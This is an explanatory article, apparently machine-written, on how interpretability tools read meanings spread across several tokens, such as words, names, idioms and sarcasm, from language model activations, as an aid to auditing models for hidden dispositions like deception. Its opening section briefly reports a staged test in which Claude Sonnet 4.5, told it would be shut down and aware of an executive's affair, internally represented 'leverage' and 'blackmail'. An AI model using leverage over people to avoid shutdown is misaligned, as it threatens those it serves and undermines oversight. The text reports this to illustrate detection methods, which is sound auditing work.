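# Detecting meanings spread across many tokens when auditing language model internals

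## Tokens, activations and meanings longer than a word

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Auditors check such models for dispositions that the output alone may not reveal, such as an intention to deceive the user. One way is to inspect the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. Models read and write text in units called tokens, each often a word or a piece of one. Most inspection tools examine the network's state at one token at a time, and several also give their results as single tokens. But many of the meanings auditors look for, such as a name, an idiom, the tone of a reply or a plan, take several tokens to express, and sometimes pages.

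*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a staged test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model plays an assistant with access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The researchers' main tool turns the model's state at one point in the text into a ranked list of tokens. As the model processed the emails, these lists included "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first part of "blackmail". Because "blackmail" is not a single token in this model, a search of the lists for that word would have found nothing. A second tool, built for whole words, showed "blackmail" at a point where the first showed only the fragment.

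### From text to activations

Before a model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens. The tokeniser splits rarer words and names into pieces, which may have no meaning of their own. In Sonnet 4.5, for example, "crookedly" ends in the tokens "ook" and "edly". Vocabularies differ between models, so the same phrase can be two tokens in one model and four in another. A token's position is its place in the sequence, and a span is any unbroken run of two or more tokens, up to a whole document.

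For each token position, the model keeps a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a stored vector for the token at that position. Each layer in turn (GPT-3 has 96) reads the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the layers up to that point. The stream's value at one position and one layer is an activation. In the early layers, an activation encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry, to get a score for every possible next token.

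A layer has two parts, attention and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that attention moves information between positions, while the MLP processes each position by itself. Attention consists of many heads working in parallel. To write to position $i$, a head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the stream $x_j$ at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. It gives each of those positions a weight $A_{ij}$, with the weights adding up to 1, and forms the mixture $r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$. Then it multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at $i$. If a head at "hole" puts a weight of 0.9 on the "black" before it, most of what it writes at "hole" comes from "black", so the MLP that follows receives information about both words at one position.

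The activation at position $t$ depends only on tokens 1 through $t$, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) sets out, so later tokens never change an earlier activation. An attention head can also read only what lower layers have already computed. If a model needs ten layers to combine the tokens of "black hole" into one meaning at one position, no later position can receive that meaning before the eleventh layer.

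Above the lowest layers, an activation rarely represents only its own token. Elhage and colleagues avoid the older word "embedding" for the residual stream partly because the stream often reserves space for information about other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the word "orange" ranked first in their list across a range of layers. In another test, a user mentions a dose of Tylenol and then writes "all my pain is gone". At "is", the list included "safely" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" when it was 8,000 mg.

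So a tool that reads a single position is not limited to the meaning of a single token. One position was also enough in the blackmail test, where the first tool was limited by the vocabulary it reported in. An auditor needs to distinguish how many positions a tool reads from how long a meaning it can express.

### What the tools read

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier. The auditor collects activations from texts with known labels, such as honest and deceptive replies, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for one label and negative for the other, where $h$ is the activation. The probe measures only the property the auditor chose in advance. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as correlational, and in practice a probe can pick up information that the model encodes but never uses. The auditor also has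 to choose where in the text to take $h$. The end of the prompt and the start of the reply are usual choices, but some studies use more positions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, compares readouts at 11 points across the input, the model's reasoning and its output.

A lens needs no labels. It maps an activation onto the model's vocabulary and ranks the entries. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. As *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains, it applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer as though no further layer were going to add anything, and the later tuned lens puts a learned correction in front of that step. The first tool in the blackmail test is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It replaces everything above layer $\ell$ with one matrix $J_\ell$, which holds the average effect that a small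 change in an activation at that layer has on the top-layer activations at the same and later positions. Gurnee and colleagues took the average over a thousand prompts. The readout is

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the vector and softmax turns scores into probabilities. All three lenses take one activation at a time. Because $W_U$ has one row per token, none of them can return an entry longer than a token.

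A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them, $h \approx \sum_k a_k d_k$, where nearly all the weights $a_k$ are zero. Researchers describe each feature by looking at the texts on which its weight is high. Gurnee and colleagues show one feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation, and another for numeric limits in general, which responds to phrases such as "strictly positive". These descriptions can be any length, so an SAE avoids the vocabulary limit. However, it still normally receives the activation from one position at a time, in both training and use.

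Probes, lenses and SAEs only read activations. To intervene, an auditor changes an activation during a run and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. The auditor can add a direction, remove it, or swap it for another. When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, it output "Soccer"; after they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, it output "Rugby". They made the swap at every token position, so the result shows that the direction matters to the answer, but not at which positions it matters.

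### Names, compounds, idioms and tone

Linguists study many of the shorter spans as multiword expressions. *Multiword Expression Processing* (Constant, Eryiǧit and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition that requires an expression to be made up of several words and to be idiomatic in some respect, if only because its words occur together unusually often. A name such as "International Business Machines" counts. Compounds vary in how idiomatic they are. A "paper card" is a card made of paper and does not count, "credit card" counts because it is the conventional term, and "green card" counts because its meaning cannot be worked out from the two words. Convention alone determines the meaning of an idiom like "kick the bucket".

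Linguists disagree about what counts as a multiword expression. *CoAM* (2024), a corpus of these expressions, leaves out proper nouns such as "Los Angeles". This dispute matters little to an auditor, because a name spreads over several tokens however linguists classify it. The difference between words and tokens matters more. "Blackmail" is a single word, so it isn't a multiword expression, but it still came out as a fragment.

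"Paper card" is compositional, unlike "green card". A phrase is compositional when its structure and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compositionality*, 2004). In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out that adding or averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" discards word order, so "black hole" and "hole black" give the same result. Keeping the word order does not solve the problem for idioms, because their meanings don't come from the ordinary meanings of their parts.

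Some strings can be read either as an idiom or literally. Constant and colleagues contrast "by and large we agree" with "he walked by and large tractors passed him". In the second sentence, "tractors" rules out the idiom, but it comes after the phrase. Activations don't reflect later text, so a tool that reads the activation at "large" may find the idiom's meaning or an undecided mixture. Only activations at "tractors" or later can reflect the settled reading.

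Tone and sarcasm are properties of a discourse, and compositionality does not account for them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, the meaning of a sentence in a compositional language cannot depend directly on what somebody said earlier or on what the speaker intends. The sarcastic meaning of "Lovely cooking", said over a burnt dinner, depends on both. It cannot be recovered from the two words alone, but it might be recovered from their activations, because attention has brought in information about the burnt dinner. Gong and colleagues compared conversations that used the same phrase sincerely and sarcastically. Their lens, which can return whole phrases, ranked "humour or irony" much higher when the phrase was sarcastic.

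### Gathered, repeated and joint meanings

A model can represent a span's meaning in at least three ways, and they require different tools. In the toy cases below, each position has one number, which measures how strongly the activation there points in the direction of interest.

A meaning is *gathered* when the activation at one position shows it, often the position of the span's last token. For "kick the bucket" in the sense of dying, the numbers at its three tokens might be 0, 0 and 5. A probe or a whole-phrase lens applied at "bucket" picks up the full signal, and an SAE can have a feature for it. None of these methods detects the meaning at "kick". An auditor who does not know which position to read can read every position and then pool the results, which means reducing them to one number. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the maximum is still 5, but the mean is 0.05, which is easy to overlook.

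A meaning is *repeated* when it is present, often weakly, at many positions. Suppose each token has a reading of 0.2 in a sarcastic passage and 0 in a sincere one, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a cut-off of 0.1, a single reading classifies passages correctly 54% of the time. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the noise to 0.1 and raises accuracy to 84%; averaging 400 raises it to 98%. Taking the maximum works poorly, because noise alone pushes the highest of 100 readings to about 2.5 and sarcasm raises it only to about 2.7. The gains from averaging will be smaller with real activations, because neighbouring positions share most of their context and their noise is not independent.

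Lenses can also miss a repeated meaning when it is weak, because it shows up only where its name outranks the rest of the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages with a marked tone, register or dialect. When the question before the passage asked the model to name the property, that name reached the top ten of the J-lens at several positions. When the question asked only for the next word, the name appeared at few positions or none, although the model's predictions still fit the property throughout. For example, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour". The absence of a meaning's name from the lens output is therefore weak evidence that the meaning itself is absent.

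A meaning is *joint* when it can be read only from several activations together. For example, suppose the activation at one position carries +1 if the text given to the model describes a bridge as safe and −1 if unsafe. The activation at a second position, in the model's reply, carries +1 if the reply describes the bridge as safe and −1 if unsafe. The auditor wants to know whether the reply matches the text, which it does if the two signs agree.

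| Text | Reply | Signs agree? | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −2 | +1 |

If the four cases are equally common, knowing one sign leaves the chance of agreement at one half. A lens or an SAE would correctly give "safe" or "unsafe" at each position, but the auditor would still have to compare them. A linear probe that receives both numbers also fails. Its score is $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$, so the scores of the two agreeing rows add up to $2c$, as do the scores of the two disagreeing rows. Classifying every row correctly would require the first total to be positive and the second to be negative, which is impossible, so the best the probe can do is three rows out of four. Multiplying the two numbers solves the task. Squaring their sum also works, giving 4 for agreement and 0 otherwise, so pooling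 preserves the meaning, but a linear step after it cannot recover that meaning.

Unbalanced data can hide the dependence on two positions. If the bridge is safe in 90% of the test cases, a probe that reads only the reply scores 90% and appears to detect false statements when it only detects the word "unsafe". Interventions are less affected by this imbalance. Flipping either sign alone always switches between agreement and disagreement, while flipping both changes nothing, which shows that the result depends on both positions.

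Whether a meaning counts as joint depends on the tool used to detect it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard models, under mild assumptions about training, different prompts give different activations at the last position with probability one. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. In principle, then, the last activation identifies the whole preceding text, including both signs, and some function of that one vector computes whether the signs agree. The theorem does not imply that this function is simple or that the vectors differ by much. Their algorithm for exact prompt recovery uses the activations at every position of a layer, and they leave efficient recovery from the last activation alone to future work. A claim that a meaning is joint should therefore specify which method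 fails to detect it, such as a linear probe on one activation.

The model can also make the comparison itself. An attention head can bring both signs to a later position, where the nonlinear MLP can write something like their product into the residual stream. The joint meaning is then gathered at one position, and a simple probe will find it. Gong and colleagues report what looks like an example. They gave a model two similar puzzles about people's ages, one of them self-contradictory, and it answered "Noor is the youngest" to both. Their lens returned "contradiction between the statements" for the faulty puzzle and "youngest person" for the sound one. The lens reads one activation at a time, but it could pick up a relation between two statements because the model had already compared them. If a model calls the bridge safe without checking that claim against the earlier text, the mismatch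 may not be readable from any single activation, and the auditor then has to read both positions to find it.

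## Finding where a word or name of several tokens is stored

An auditor first needs to find out whether a span's meaning is gathered at one position, and from which layer on. If it is, a single reading there is enough. Words and names are a good place to start because the meaning of a word like "northeastern" is undisputed, so the auditor can check the answer. The tokeniser of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which relates to north or east. The last piece, "astern", is the first position with access to the whole word.

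### Token identity fades at the end of a word

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) began with the idea that the activation at a name's last token might encode the tokens before it. The activation at "Wars", for instance, might encode "Star". To test this, they trained linear probes to predict the token at position $t+i$ from the activation at position $t$, where $i$ runs from −3 to 1. They trained a separate probe for each offset and each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, on 428,000 tokens of general text.

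The probes were tested on 5,063 prompts about known subjects, such as "Mount Passel is in". When they read the last token of a name, their accuracy at recovering the preceding tokens, and even the last token itself, dropped within the early layers. The researchers call this drop token erasure. Accuracy fell much less at the first and middle tokens of names. When the whole name was a single token, the probes recovered the token before it nearly every time.

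They then split 500 Wikipedia articles at the spaces, ran the Llama-2-7b probes on the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words, and found the same drop. For "northeastern", a probe applied to "astern" after layer 1 can usually still identify "he" and "astern", but by layer 9 it often cannot. Names and other sequences were about equally rare in the probes' training text, so a shortage of names there is unlikely to explain the drop.

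Feucht and colleagues infer that the early layers replace the arbitrary pieces with a representation of the word. That is plausible, but the probes only show that the pieces become harder to recover, not that the word's meaning is now represented. "Erasure" is also a strong term, since by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues the last activation still identifies those tokens in principle, even though a linear probe can't recover them.

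### Turning the drop into a score

To find units that nobody has listed in advance, the researchers turned the drop into an erasure score. For a span of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, it is

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\big[\,s(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + s(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\,\big]}{2n+1}.$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the probability that the layer-1 probe gives to the correct token at $t+i$, minus the probability that the layer-9 probe gives it. The sign $s(t,i)$ is +1 if that token lies inside the span and −1 if it lies before the span's start. A drop in probability between the two layers therefore raises the score for tokens inside the span and lowers it for tokens before the span. The separate term $\delta(q,0)$ measures the drop for the last token itself.

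This example uses invented numbers for "northeastern" in the phrase "in the northeastern". At "astern", the probability drops by 0.8 for "astern" itself, 0.7 for "he" and 0.6 for "ort". At "he", it drops by 0.3 each for "ort" and "n", and at "ort" it drops by 0.3 for "n". All other drops are zero.

| Candidate span | Drops inside | Drops before the start | Divisor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the + n + ort + he + astern | 3.0 | 0 | 11 | 0.27 |
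| n + ort + he + astern | 3.0 | 0 | 9 | 0.33 |
| ort + he + astern | 2.4 | 0.6 | 7 | 0.26 |
| he + astern | 1.5 | 1.2 | 5 | 0.06 |

The full word scores highest, but only by a small margin. The score covers only the two tokens before each position, so the reading at "astern" contributes nothing about "n". If the middle tokens still encoded "n", the full word would score 0.27 and "ortheastern" 0.34, and the method would cut off the first letter. Something similar seems to happen in practice, since the published list for Llama-2-7b includes "enn State".

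To build such a list, the researchers score every possible span in a document, accept the highest-scoring one, then keep accepting the next highest that does not overlap those already accepted until they have covered the document. They keep the spans of several tokens that occur more than once and average their scores. The 500 Wikipedia articles gave about 1,800 entries for Llama-2-7b, among them "North Dakota", "Mediterranean" and "intermittently". Of these, 30.6% were words of several tokens and 14.3% were names. The list contained only 1.6% of the words and names it could have contained. Some were probably missing because the researchers dropped spans that occurred only once.

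On Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the entries were words or names. Its vocabulary is four times as large, so it needs to split fewer words, and Feucht and colleagues point to longer units in its list, such as "gold medalists". The list also contains apparent errors such as "order of the NK", though some of these could be real units, since no reference list of a model's true units exists. The erasure pattern is convincing as an average over 80,000 words, but the score is unreliable for any one span, so a high score only justifies a closer look and a low score is very weak evidence that the span is not a unit.

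### Testing for the word itself

A more direct test is whether the model can produce a word from the activation at the word's last token. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, put that activation in place of the X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". Llama-2-7b wrote out the full word 64% of the time when given activations from layers 5 to 7. It could not produce 22.6% of the words from any layer's activation.

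They also made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier that compares an activation with its nearest neighbours distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at the last token. At the token before it, in words of at least three tokens, its accuracy was only 61%. If the model were merely registering that certain pieces often occur together, the two accuracies should have been much closer.

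*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) explains how a word comes to be stored at its last token. The researchers split words that are normally single tokens and compared the late-layer activation at the last piece with the one for the unsplit word. In Llama-2-7b, "po" + "or" ended up close to "poor" (cosine similarity 0.91, where 1 means the same direction), but "err" + "or" stayed far from "error" (0.48). They then copied the output of a single component from a successful run into a failed one. For pairs that share their last piece, like these two, copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap to the successful word. For pairs that share their first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer's MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last position, and the MLP combines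 it with the piece already there.

This takes few layers. For words split in two, the activation after layer 2 was enough to close 80% of the gap. Words split in six needed the activation after layer 6. The same pattern appeared in all twelve models tested. For words split in two, models with the now common rotary position encoding needed one to five layers, while older designs with a learned vector for each absolute position needed five to ten.

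Assembly sometimes fails. After "advance" + "d", Llama-2-7b predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had started a new word. In ordinary text, a probe at layer 2 separated clear successes from clear failures with an AUROC of 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The design has a serious limitation, which Busigin and Pinter acknowledge, because it needs a single-token version of each word for comparison. Rare words, technical terms and most proper names have none, and these are often what an auditor is looking for.

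### Names and the facts that come with them

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives early evidence that information about a named subject is stored at the name's last token. The researchers used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 and GPT-J complete correctly. At several positions they projected the activation onto the vocabulary, as the logit lens does, and measured what share of the top 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share reached nearly 50% at the name's last token, well above the other positions. For "Joe Montana", the top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The model also uses this information. When the researchers blocked attention in the middle and upper layers from the end of the prompt to the name, the probability of the right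 answer fell by up to 60%.

Geva and colleagues traced most of these facts to the early MLPs, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models the early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs. In both cases, the position is the name's last token. An auditor can mostly ignore the difference when reading the activation after a complete layer, but not when intervening on the MLPs alone.

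A more important limit is that the last token's activation is often not enough to reproduce the whole name. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) trained a vector that prompts a model to write out a name from one activation. Using only the last token's activation, the best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. The figure for random three-token sequences was only 9%, so a general ability to replay recent tokens does not explain the result. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, improved from 64% to 93% when it could also see the original sentence.

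How often a name occurs in training text mattered more than how many tokens it has. The last activation seems to hold the name itself when the name is common, but for a rare name it may hold just enough for the model to find the name again in the text. The 65% is a lower bound because the scoring counts "New York City" as wrong when the text has "NYC". Morand and colleagues also averaged the activations over all of a name's tokens. This recovered the name more often but made it harder to get from a landmark to its country, so the best position for reading a name's spelling may not be the best one for reading facts about it.

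### Attention heads that copy whole words

A researcher may be able to read a word at its last token even if the model does not read it there. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found attention heads that do read words at their last token. Earlier work had described induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by copying the next token from its first occurrence. The new study looked for heads that copy information about more than one token. For example, "waxwing" is split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt has random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, so that "w" should come next. The researchers copied one head's output at that point into a prompt whose first half they had replaced with other tokens, and measured the probability of "ax" one step later. A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability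 of "w" but not of "ax".

The heads that passed tend to attend to the ends of words. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", heads that copy single tokens attend to "window", while the whole-word heads, called concept induction heads, attend to "ane". Disabling the concept induction heads in Llama-2-7b made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but did not impair its copying of nonsense. Disabling the single-token heads had the opposite effect, and the model began to paraphrase sentences it would otherwise have repeated word for word. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the results for disabling single-token heads in Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

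The whole-word heads carry information that is largely independent of language. The researchers took the outputs of the top 80 heads from a prompt translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". This is the most useful evidence here for an auditor, because it shows that the model retrieves a word's meaning from the word's last token and uses it.

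The same heads can be used to filter activations. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) adds up the matrices these 80 heads use to read and write, and multiplies a last-token activation by the sum. On analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, filtered activations from Llama-2-7b gave the right nearest neighbour up to 80% of the time, against 47% for raw ones. A raw activation at the end of a word also encodes its spelling and grammar, which can obscure the meaning in a simple comparison of vectors.

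### Summaries at full stops

The meaning of a whole sentence may also collect at one token. The usual source for this is a side observation by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They trained linear probes to predict when the New York Times had published a headline. The probes predicted noticeably better from the activation at a full stop added to the end of the headline than from the activation at its last word. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that full stops hold some summary of the sentence, but did not test this further.

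*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that commas and full stops act as a partial bottleneck for information about positive and negative feeling. When the question followed immediately, changing the activation at the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrase before it. With 22 irrelevant tokens before the question, the ratio rose to 1.15.

Later work shows how much this depends on the model. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. They then set activations to zero, either at the full stops and question marks or everywhere else. The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of a DeepSeek model's 24, and none of Gemma's. Zeroing is crude, since such activations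 never occur in normal use, but the differences between models are too large to assume that a new model summarises at full stops.

The activations at a full stop can also carry information from earlier sentences. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, four sentences each, and probed the activations at the full stops. They could read the current character's trait almost perfectly. They could also read the previous character's trait, which was encoded in largely separate directions. The model used this second encoding to work out who came after whom and whether neighbouring characters conflicted, but not to answer direct questions such as whether anyone in the story is tall. An auditor who finds "dishonest" at a full stop may therefore be reading the previous character's trait.

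Bogdan and Lindsey also found that many large models fail on sentences like "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", which put two such relations on one token, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handle them correctly. Newer models may therefore store such relations differently, so an auditor should repeat these tests on the model being audited.

### Which positions to read first

To find where a word or name is stored, the auditor should start with its last token and try every layer from the bottom to about the middle. The auditor should next try the closing full stop or comma, especially when looking for what a whole sentence says. If later words decide what the span means, as they can with idioms, the auditor can enter the sentence twice and read the span's last token in the second copy. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) does this for names. The auditor should compare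 every reading with what the same method gives for the second-to-last token and for a nonsense string with the same ending.

If a reading fails and the model also misuses the word, as with "advance" + "d", the model has probably not assembled the meaning, and searching other positions is pointless. If the model uses a name correctly but the auditor cannot read it from any layer of the last token, the auditor should try again with the original text in view. If the name appears only then, the model probably looks it up in the name's earlier tokens, so the auditor has to read those as well.

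When a meaning can be read as clearly from earlier tokens as from the last one, it may be repeated across the tokens, or the model may have guessed the word or name before it was complete, as it can from "The Eiff". Pooling activations across tokens helps detect a repeated meaning but can obscure one stored mainly at a single token. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average activations over whole conversation turns and leave open how this interacts with storage at particular tokens.

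The best evidence that a model does not gather a span's meaning at its last token comes from an intervention. The auditor replaces the activation at that token with one from a different name, one layer at a time, and checks whether the model's answers switch to the new name. A failure at one layer proves little, because the layer may be too low for the model to have combined the pieces yet, or so high that later positions have already copied the result. But if the replacement fails at every layer, and replacing the activations at all of the span's positions together works, the model is using more than the last token.

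## Tracing idioms, whose parts do not give the meaning

The phrase "against the grain" can describe the direction in which a carpenter sands wood or a decision that conflicts with a person's inclinations. Only the context determines which meaning applies, which makes idioms a harder test of an auditor's tools than a word like "northeastern". A tool that responds only to wording will give the same reading for both uses, so one of its readings will be wrong.

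### What linguists have already collected

Noun compounds such as "eager beaver" (a keen worker) keep their two words together, so an auditor can search for them as a fixed string. Idioms built around a verb are less stable. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024) point out in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* that "kick the bucket" often loses its figurative meaning in the passive ("the bucket was kicked by him") or when another word comes in between ("kicked the tin bucket"). Other idioms keep their figurative meaning better after such changes.

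Idiomaticity is also a matter of degree. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) uses 280 English and 180 Portuguese noun compounds that people rated from 0 (idiomatic) to 5 (compositional). The English ratings averaged 0.95 for idiomatic compounds such as "gravy train", 2.34 for partly compositional ones such as "grandfather clock", and 4.13 for compositional ones such as "research project". An auditor can test a tool on compounds from across this scale. If its readings get worse as the ratings fall, either the tool or the model is probably building the meaning from the separate words.

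Several datasets label idioms in sentences as literal or figurative. VNC-Tokens has almost 3,000 sentences for 60 verb-noun combinations, and MAGPIE has 56,622 examples of 1,756 idioms. However, most of the literal examples in MAGPIE change the form of the idiom, as "kicked the tin bucket" does, so a probe could score well just by detecting the change. Mi and colleagues built DICE to remove this shortcut. It has 402 idioms in 2,066 sentences, half literal and half figurative, and each idiom has the same form in both.

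A probe trained on DICE could also take another shortcut, learning to tell short machine-written sentences from long human ones. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, which average 15 words, while the figurative ones come from existing collections and average 28. An auditor should first match the literal and figurative sentences for length and style.

### Vectors that follow the wording

He and colleagues tested whether a compound's vector reflects its meaning or its words. They took sentences such as "John Paul II was an effective front man for the catholic church" and replaced the compound with a synonym for the whole compound ("representative"), with synonyms for its separate words ("forepart woman") or with random words of similar frequency ("battlefront serviceman"). They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after each replacement. If the vectors follow meaning,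 "representative" should be much closer to "front man" than "forepart woman" is.

On average, the true synonym was no closer, in models ranging from Word2Vec, which has one fixed vector per word, to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. When the researchers compared whole English sentences, even the random replacements scored high because the sentences shared over 91% of their words. The true synonym should have had its largest advantage for idioms, since replacing each word with a synonym preserves the meaning of "research project" but not of "eager beaver". In ordinary English sentences, the advantage instead grew as phrases were rated more compositional, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 in seven models and 0.17 in Llama 2.

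This result reflects one way of reading activations more than what the models represent. He and colleagues averaged the vectors over the compound's tokens and the last four layers. For "grey matter" in Llama 2, the average includes the activation at "grey", which cannot reflect "matter" because that word comes later. An auditor who compares averages like these will mostly be comparing individual words, even if the activation at the last token encodes the compound's meaning.

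*IdioLink* (Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for use in search. Given a figurative use of an idiom like "break the ice", a model had to rank passages expressing the same idea, such as easing the tension, above passages about real ice. The score was the share of correct passages among the top $R$, where $R$ is the number of correct passages in the collection. Averaging only the vectors of the idiom's own tokens in the query, instead of using a vector for the whole query, raised this score by 12 points on average. Adding an instruction that pointed to the idiom brought the gain to 22 points, but even the best combination reached only 59%.

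### Whether the model understood the idiom

Before blaming a tool for a wrong reading, the auditor should check whether the model interpreted the idiom correctly. Mi and colleagues asked 13 models to classify each DICE sentence as literal or figurative. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters classified 88% of the sentences correctly, but it got every sentence right for only 60% of the idioms. For GPT-4o, the figures were 84% and 49%.

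This drop alone does not show that the models rely on shallow cues, though Mi and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. DICE has about five sentences per idiom, so a model with 88% accuracy and randomly scattered errors would get every sentence right for roughly 54% of idioms. The lopsided errors of some older models are a better sign. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters classified all the figurative sentences correctly for 93% of idioms, but all the literal ones for only 25%.

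Later models also tend to favor the figurative meaning. Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages, not including English, for *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*. They gave models each idiom in a sentence or a dialogue, with four possible meanings to choose from. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 chose correctly for 97.0% of figurative uses and 35.2% of literal uses. Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the figurative meaning by 79 percentage points. Mixtral, an older and generally weaker model, had almost no such preference and scored 67% on literal uses in the same three languages.

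The test may exaggerate the problem. Asking what a phrase means invites the dictionary answer, and the researchers wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues, so some fit the sentences poorly. But native speakers scored 99% on a sample of the Russian questions, where the best proprietary model scored 65%, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Newer models may do better. If a lens shows "die" in a sentence about a real bucket, the lens may be accurate, because the model itself may have taken the phrase as an idiom.

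### Two readings at once

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model computes the figurative and literal meanings of an idiom. The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3.2-1B and repeated the main experiments on three other models of up to 8 billion parameters. They chose 245 idioms whose literal meaning people find plausible and put them in sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The figurative meaning should lead the model to continue with "old" or "sick", and the literal meaning with "angry" or "mad".

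To get a list of such words for each idiom, they gave a larger model a figurative paraphrase, such as "He would die because he was so", and a literal one, such as "He would kick the container because he was so". They took the 20 tokens whose scores rose most from the literal paraphrase to the figurative one, and the 20 whose scores fell most. The figurative score $F$ is the total probability that the small model gives to the first list, and the literal score $L$ is the total for the second.

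The researchers then disabled parts of the model one at a time by replacing each part's output, at the idiom's tokens only, with its average over all the idiom sentences. Disabling the attention or the MLP in layers 0 to 3 lowered $F$ and raised $L$. For attention, the effect was clearest in layer 1, where $F$ fell by 0.30 and $L$ rose by 0.16. From layer 4 on, disabling either part had little effect. The same changes in layer 1 did much less damage to the two paraphrases, so idioms depend on these early layers more than ordinary phrases do.

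Oh and colleagues also disabled each attention head separately and picked the 20 that did most to raise the figurative score and lower the literal one. Of these, 18 are in layers 0 to 3. They then copied the outputs of these heads and of the early MLPs from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase. $F$ rose by 0.17 and $L$ fell by 0.29, while copying random parts changed almost nothing. The standard deviation for $F$ was 0.49, so for many idioms the transfer probably had little effect on $F$ or even lowered it.

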